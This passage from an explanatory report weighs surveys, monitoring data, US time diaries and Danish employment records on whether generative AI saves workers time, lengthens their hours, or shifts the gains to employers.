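| Zoom, by Morning Consult | February–March 2026 | 1,047 US knowledge workers | At least 30 minutes a day for 76% of AI users, an hour or more for 43% |
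| US Census Bureau | March 2026 | US workers who had used AI on the job in the past week | 1–2 hours a week for 31%, 3–4 hours for 15%, more than 4 hours for 15% |
| BCG | June 2026 | 8,989 regular AI users | At least 8 hours a week for 52% |
| Codreanu and colleagues, for Google and MIT | September 2026 | 637 US and UK scientists | Just under 7 hours a week, among those with a net saving |
| Hubstaff, by Pollfish | October 2026 | 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs | At least 1 hour a week for 76% of those who save time, 4 hours or more for 32% |

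The 7.5 hours a week that LSE's survey reports AI users save would cut a 40-hour week to 32.5 hours. If AI users had taken that time off, they would already have nearly the week that Sanders proposes.

The Census Bureau's figures are far lower. Even if everyone below the top band saved the most their answer allowed, and the 39% outside the three bands saved an hour each, the 15% in the top band would have to save about 39 hours a week each to bring the average up to LSE's 7.5. Some of the gap comes from whom the surveys covered. The Census Bureau counts a person who opened ChatGPT once in the past week, but BCG wouldn't class that person as a regular user. Even so, the surveys seem unlikely to have all measured the same thing.

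Some of the figures also grew when people repeated them. OpenAI's average is "per active day", presumably a day on which someone uses ChatGPT. Saving 50 minutes per active day adds up to 4 hours 10 minutes a week for someone who uses it every working day, but only 1 hour 40 minutes for someone who uses it on two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*, multiplied the figure by a team of 50 to get 33 to 50 hours of "recovered productivity" every day. That holds only if all 50 people use ChatGPT every day and spend the saved time producing something.

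LSE made a similar slip when it called people with AI training "2x more productive" than those without. The trained group saved 11 hours a week and the untrained group saved 5. If both work 40 hours, the trained person does work that would once have taken 51 hours and the untrained person does work that would have taken 45, a difference of 13%. Training may not explain all of that difference, since employers may train the staff whose jobs suit AI best.

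### What they say they do with it

In Hubstaff's poll, 39% said they used the saved time to finish work earlier, 26% put it into additional tasks and 15% said little had changed. Finishing earlier was the most common answer, and most people would call that relief, but Hubstaff's press release, *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026), says the time isn't turning into "either relief for employees or added output".

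The same poll contains the clearest survey evidence of growing workloads. Among AI users, 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, and 5% said less. That nine-to-one ratio is unlikely to be explained by people's tendency to notice new demands more than tasks that disappear. The poll didn't establish that AI was the reason, and Hubstaff didn't weight the answers to match the workforce.

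Zoom's survey seems to conflict with ActivTrak's finding, mostly because of how *Fortune* reported it. Royle wrote on 6 December 2026 that workers were using time saved by AI to sneak in gym classes and run errands. Fortune (2026) had published much the same story on 25 March, the day Zoom announced the survey, so the research wasn't new in December. Zoom asked AI users whether they *would* use saved time for a proper lunch break, and 80% said yes. The errands and exercise come from a separate question about what people do at lunch besides eating, so the survey didn't show that workers were using time saved by AI for them.

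Three quarters of Zoom's respondents ate while working at their desks at least once a week, and 35% skipped lunch at least once. Half of Generation Z, the youngest workers, said AI saved them an hour or more a day, compared with a third of Generation X, yet 43% of Generation Z skipped lunch in a typical week, compared with 31% of Generation X. AI use doesn't necessarily explain the skipped lunches, since Denver had the lowest AI use of the six cities Zoom examined separately, and half of its respondents skipped lunch at least three days a week.

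The scientists come closest to the promise of better work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists put most of the time they saved back into research, which is presumably what most of them want to do. But the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI speeds up analysis and writing more than laboratory experiments.

BCG (2026) found that more than half of frontline staff, meaning office employees who don't manage others, didn't put the time they saved with AI into strategic work. Two thirds of them said they got little or no guidance on what to do with it. Some of the employees who didn't do more strategic work may have gone home on time instead, though managers might see the saved time as wasted.

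The survey result closest to ActivTrak's comes from Jabra, which makes headsets and conference cameras. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* that 85% of more than 6,000 knowledge workers were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while 35% said at least one part of their work had shrunk. About half spent more time on strategic planning, but nearly as many spent more on administration.

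Jabra asked about every change over the year, whatever its cause, so someone who had been promoted or whose colleague had left would also report doing more. Jabra found that 64% of frequent AI users collaborated more than a year earlier, whereas in Kemp's report on Gallup's survey, most of the frequent users said AI had not changed their collaboration. Both findings can be true if people collaborate more for other reasons, in which case Jabra's figures are weak evidence that AI adds to work.

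### Why self-reports can mislead

None of these surveys timed people's work before they started using AI. Respondents had to imagine how long last week's work would have taken without it, and people are bad at this. In Microsoft's laboratory experiments, Copilot users thought they had saved three times as much time as they had. Dividing OpenAI's 40 to 60 minutes by three gives about 13 to 20. That is only a guess, since the tools and tasks differed, but it is close to the result of the field experiment, where offering people Copilot cut their email time by 17 minutes a day.

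People who get little out of AI also tend to stop using it, which raises the average benefit among those who remain. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 45% of people who use AI for one or two purposes say it makes them more productive, compared with 90% of those who use it for seven or more. OpenAI found a similar pattern in time saved and concluded that the benefits grow with "depth of use". Some of the benefit probably does, but the same pattern would appear even if wider use helped nobody, because a translator who finds AI useful for one thing will try it for others, while a nurse who doesn't will stop.

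Estimates of time saved can easily omit the time spent checking AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying AI output, which is more than 1 hour 45 minutes of a seven-hour saving. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by the research institute Epoch AI, workers reported saving time on only 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work. On the rest, writing instructions and checking the results probably took up the time AI saved.

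Epoch AI's survey also suggests that workers rarely correct AI output heavily. They used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and thoroughly reworked only 5%. But light editing by the sender can leave more work for the recipient. In Hubstaff's poll, 45% of AI users spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing colleagues' AI output. A survey by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, cited by Fortune, found that 77% of employees thought AI-generated work took longer to review than human work.

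A survey of only the people who send AI output counts the time they save but not the time recipients spend dealing with it. Even a survey of everyone will miss that time unless it includes a question about other people's AI output.

Nearly all the sponsors also have something to sell. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025), it published its survey "amid lingering skepticism of the economic benefits of AI". Google, which employs many of the researchers behind the study of scientists, sells Gemini. Protiviti and BCG sell advice on adopting AI. Zoom (2026) used its findings to launch a campaign for its AI assistant, and its marketing chief said that with AI "time isn't just saved, it's returned to people".

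A survey's sponsor can get a result that suits it without falsifying anything, because it chooses whom to ask and which answer to put in the headline. The Census Bureau has no AI product, and its figures imply one of the smallest time savings in the table.

### An hour saved in a fuller day

Reports of saved time could be accurate and still be consistent with ActivTrak's records. For example, a museum fundraiser's screen work might have taken six hours a day before AI and five with it. She also starts applying to small foundations that the museum used to ignore, which takes her an hour and a half a day and would have taken three hours without AI. She could then accurately report that AI saves her two and a half hours a day, even though her screen work has grown by half an hour.

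| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much less time does her old work take? | 6 h − 5 h | 1 h saved |
| How much extra time would today's work have taken without AI? | 9 h − 6 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min saved |
| How has her recorded screen time changed? | 6 h 30 min − 6 h | 30 min more |

She can truthfully report in a survey that AI saves her an hour a day, even while her employer's software records half an hour more work. A question about time saved gives her no reason to think of the foundation applications.

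The Census Bureau essentially asked the second question, how much extra time people would have needed without AI. If the fundraiser doubles her new applications, her screen time rises to eight hours, and her answer rises from 2 hours 30 minutes to four hours. With this wording, the more work AI leads someone to take on, the more time it seems to save. A high figure from such a survey can therefore reflect a heavier workload.

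The problem gets worse when AI lets people do things they couldn't do before, as 75% of the workers in OpenAI's survey said it did. Suppose a recruiter who can't program uses AI to build a small scheduling tool in an afternoon. Without AI, it might have taken her three weeks, but she would never have tried. She has saved three weeks compared with building the tool without AI, but spent an extra afternoon compared with not building it at all.

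People may also overlook prompts they send in the evening, a habit Counts describes, but monitoring software on a company laptop would record them.

### Which promise ActivTrak's data test

ActivTrak's data provide almost no evidence on whether tasks take less time with AI, because its software doesn't log tasks or how many of them people finish. Altemus nevertheless wrote that most employees "barely use or save time with AI", citing the finding that most AI users spend less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. She compared that share with the 30% of their work that employees in a McKinsey survey expected AI to replace within a year.

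Those percentages measure different things. If ChatGPT takes two minutes to produce a report that used to take two hours, it has replaced a quarter of an eight-hour day's work while taking up less than half a percent of the day. Low use still makes large savings less plausible. AI users in ActivTrak's full sample averaged four or five minutes a day in AI tools, so each minute would have to save about ten minutes of work to match OpenAI's figure. Hubstaff's *The AI Productivity Shift Report* puts AI at 4% of work time, five times ActivTrak's share.

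ActivTrak's data are only weak evidence about whether AI makes work better. AI users' loss of focus time counts slightly against that promise, as does their extra time in business management tools, if much of that was paperwork. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* is more informative because it is based on a survey of a random sample of US employees. Among employees at organizations that have introduced AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

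ActivTrak tested the promise of shorter hours more directly than any other promise about AI. Even if AI saved the 10,584 adopters time, they didn't spend less time in email, chat or business software during the first 180 days. Whether or not AI caused the increases, this is fairly good evidence that recorded work doesn't shrink by itself soon after people adopt AI. It is weaker evidence about the length of the working day, which the before-and-after table doesn't include.

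It also can't refute Gates and Huang, because they were talking about what AI could do one day, and people who used the tools of 2023 to 2025 for a few minutes a day are a poor test of that. For their forecast to come true, employers would need a reason to let people work fewer hours, but Mauch told Bloomberg that in such a productivity-driven economy, "if we get some, we want more".

Sanders's case for a law is compatible with AI saving time. If AI frees an hour and the employer fills it with other work, ActivTrak's software records the same full day as it would if AI had saved no time.

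## Time diaries and employment records on working hours

Unlike ActivTrak's data, time diaries and government employment records also cover people whose employers don't monitor them. Of two AI studies based on such sources, one found longer hours in American jobs suited to AI, and the other found no change in hours among Danish workers who use it.

### Longer hours in American diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did the previous day in 15-minute steps. The December 2025 draft covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, each interviewed once between 2004 and 2023, and excludes the technology sector.

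Because the diaries don't show who used AI, Jiang and colleagues relied on *exposure*, an estimate of how relevant AI is to an occupation's tasks. To test the effect of ChatGPT, they took scores from earlier research that used a language model to assess, based on task descriptions, whether ChatGPT could help people do each occupation's tasks better. They compared how hours changed from 2022 to 2023 in more and less exposed occupations.

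Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The extra work is about a tenth of the sample's average working week, which is 35.2 hours because the sample includes part-timers, days off and some unemployed people. The increase appeared only in occupations where people usually worked less than 45 hours a week.

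An increase of 3.75 hours a week is a very large effect for ChatGPT's first year. Suppose the share of people using AI was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. To raise the average by that much, each of those additional users would have needed to work an extra 12.5 hours a week. Something else probably contributed, unless AI also lengthened the hours of people who didn't use it.

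Jiang and colleagues argue that the public didn't expect ChatGPT, so the timing suggests the new technology was the cause. They also adjusted for changes affecting whole states or industries, but that wouldn't account for a change specific to desk jobs in 2023, such as a shift in how often people worked from home.

In a second test covering all 20 years, they had a GPT model compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 highly cited AI patents. The same move up the exposure ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours when they compared each occupation with itself over time. The patents cover much more than chatbots, including handwriting annotation (2000) and Apple's touch gestures (2013). Management analysts score near the top and barbers near the bottom, so the score may partly measure how much of a job people do on a computer.

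### Monitoring and competition

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours partly by productivity. If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, both the worker and the employer have a reason to add hours. Consistent with this, the link with hours over the 20 years was somewhat stronger, at 2.8 hours, when they ranked occupations by how much AI complements people's work rather than replacing it.

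Monitoring is another part of the explanation. Among 65 occupations that people could do from home, those better suited to AI surveillance had longer working weeks after the pandemic began in 2020. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of suitability was associated with 2.2 more hours a week. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such pattern.

If surveillance lengthens hours, the employees ActivTrak monitors may work longer than similar people elsewhere, whether or not they use AI. But Jiang and colleagues again estimated exposure from job descriptions and didn't observe which employers monitored their staff. Monitoring that was in place throughout also couldn't explain an increase after someone adopted AI.

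Finally, competition affects how AI changes working hours. A worker with several job offers can insist on keeping some of the gain from AI as free time. Where employers had the most vacancies relative to staff, the increase in hours linked to AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller. Competition for customers has the opposite effect, because companies pass the gain on through lower prices or better service and have less left to share with employees. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, as only one of the two measures gave a clear result.

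### No change in Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI chatbots. In late 2024, about 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited answered. They worked at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect first, including accounting, teaching, law and software development. The researchers linked the answers to monthly government records of hours and earnings up to December 2024, and compared users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release.

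They found no effect on hours or earnings, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, which is 44 minutes in a 37-hour week. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. The paper's better-known May 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1%, so the newer estimate is slightly less precise.

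The Danish data also show how a simple comparison of users and non-users can mislead. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged AI, and 4% more if it didn't, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Someone with records from 2024 alone could easily have concluded that AI raises pay. ActivTrak's October comparison of workdays has the same weakness.

Users in the 2025 version reported average time savings of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. In the newer version, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This is nearly the opposite of what Suh and Oh found in South Korea, but it fits Mauch's claim that other work fills the freed capacity.

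AI also created work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users reported new workloads because of them, and 8% had taken on new kinds of tasks. The share with new kinds of tasks roughly doubled where employers promoted AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or checking that its use followed the rules. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots still had new work because of them.

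This supports the Berkeley researchers' observation that AI creates work for colleagues as well as users. But most users reported no new workload, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI intensifies nearly everyone's job.

### Why the two studies can disagree

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, based on a nationally representative US survey, found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. According to the St. Louis Fed's column of the same name (2026), only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using AI. An average for a highly exposed occupation can therefore include many people who never use AI. It can also hide opposite changes, for example if half the paralegals in a city work three hours more and the other half three hours less.

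Comparing individuals has a different weakness, which is that it misses effects shared by AI users and non-users. Suppose AI makes same-day replies possible, so clients start expecting them from every accountant, and all accountants work two hours more a week. The American method, which compares accountants with barbers, would detect the increase. The Danish method compares accountants who use AI with accountants who don't, so it would show no effect.

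Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations accounted for a stable 20% of all hours worked in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived. If hours in those occupations had risen by 10% while hours in other jobs stayed the same, the occupations' share would have reached about 21.6%. A large hidden increase is therefore unlikely, unless employment in those occupations fell at the same time.

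Employment records are more likely to omit unpaid work. A lawyer on a fixed salary who answers email until ten at night would report those hours in a time diary, but her employer probably wouldn't report them to the Danish authorities. If AI mainly adds unpaid evening work, both studies could be right.

Both studies could also be right if workers in the two countries have different bargaining power, which Jiang and colleagues think matters a great deal. Danish teachers, for instance, have centralized collective agreements. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even in marketing and software development, where people negotiate their own pay, so bargaining systems can't fully explain the difference.

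Both studies cover early AI tools, since the American diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. ActivTrak's October 2026 figures have the advantage of covering work done that year.

### What a count of hours leaves out

Danish records would show little change for the insurance clerk who went from handling 18 complaints a day to 32, because she still has a full-time job. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that the paid working week did not generally get longer, but it provides little evidence about whether work became more intense.

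It cannot show that work became easier either, because the South Korean workers who rested more during the day could also have had the same official hours as before.

Diaries are a little more informative about breaks. A person who gives up a half-hour lunch five days a week works two and a half more hours a week without arriving earlier or leaving later. Some of the 3.75 hours that Jiang and colleagues found could therefore come from shorter breaks rather than longer days. The leisure that people lost over the 20 years is consistent with this, since it was mostly relaxing, socializing and other time away from screens. But those categories also cover evenings and weekends, so the figures don't show how much of the loss came from breaks.

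### How the sizes compare with ActivTrak's

The table below converts the estimates into minutes per working day, assuming a five-day week and, for Denmark, 37 hours.

| Source | Who is compared | Difference per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT test | More and less exposed occupations, 2022 to 2023 | 45 minutes more work |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2004–2023 | The same occupations as exposure grew | 14 minutes more work |
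| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users and non-users, before and after ChatGPT | No effect, with a margin of about 9 minutes |
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | AI users and non-users at one time | Workday 48–90 minutes longer |

The 45 minutes from the diaries is close to the bottom of ActivTrak's range, but ActivTrak's workday includes breaks, while the diary figure covers only work. The diary figure is also a difference between occupations, and many people in those occupations didn't use AI. If AI users accounted for the whole difference, the gap between them and non-users would have to be much larger than 45 minutes.

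The conflict with the Danish data is clearer. An extra 48 minutes on non-users' average day of 7.6 hours is an increase of more than 10%, at least five times the largest increase consistent with those data. Either most of ActivTrak's gap existed before people took up AI, as the Danish pay gap did, or the extra time doesn't appear in official hours, or the newer tools have much stronger effects. The first explanation seems the most likely, because it requires only the kind of selection seen directly in the Danish records.

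Neither study measures email or chat, so neither can be used to check ActivTrak's March figures for each category. But if those categories had covered all productive time, the implied increase of at least 1 hour 47 minutes a day would be nearly nine hours a week, more than twice the highest estimate from the diaries.

### Who receives the gain

Suppose AI lets a translator finish 25% more pages in the same 40-hour week. If her salary stays the same, each page costs the agency 20% less in wages. The agency can keep that money or pass it to customers through lower prices. It could also raise her pay by 25%, or let her go home after 32 hours, when she has finished as many pages as she used to in 40.

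In Denmark, the gain didn't raise workers' pay. Among chatbot users, 97.7% said AI had made no difference to their earnings, and the official records show no effect either. It is less clear whether employers gained, because Humlum and Vestergaard had company financial data only up to 2022. They suggest that workers may also accept unchanged pay because AI makes their jobs easier or more engaging.

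Danish chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of the few who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. But people often change occupation because the new job pays more, so a fairer test of AI's role would compare these workers with people who switched without using AI.

The American evidence on pay is mixed. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. But higher earnings don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. Someone who earns 5% more but works 10% longer makes about 4.5% less per hour.

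Jiang and colleagues found higher hourly wages where AI complements people's work. But they calculated salaried workers' hourly wages by dividing weekly earnings by the hours those workers said they usually work. A manager who has begun working late but still reports a usual week of 40 hours would appear to earn more per hour than she does.

Payroll records are more recent and don't depend on anyone's memory. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. They found that companies were adjusting employment rather than base pay. Mainly because of reduced hiring, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs.

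If AI is the reason young workers' employment has fallen, employers may be taking part of the gain as a smaller wage bill, while people they would have hired go without the job. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures don't establish the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, and it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged AI use.

Jiang and colleagues think the gain goes largely to companies and their customers. They estimate that an extra hour in employees' average working week is associated with a return on assets about a quarter of a percentage point higher, compared with an average return of 5.4%. But they predicted each company's hours from its workforce's exposure to AI instead of measuring them, so the higher returns could come from AI itself rather than from longer hours.

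There may also be less extra output to divide than the question implies. In South Korea, 36% of AI users told Suh and Oh that their output had fallen, and about half had saved little or no time. Time savings in the United States are also uneven. *AI and Time at Work*, a survey by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all hours saved, and that savings rose steeply with income and seniority. Where workers keep the gain as free time, most of it is probably going to people who were already well paid.
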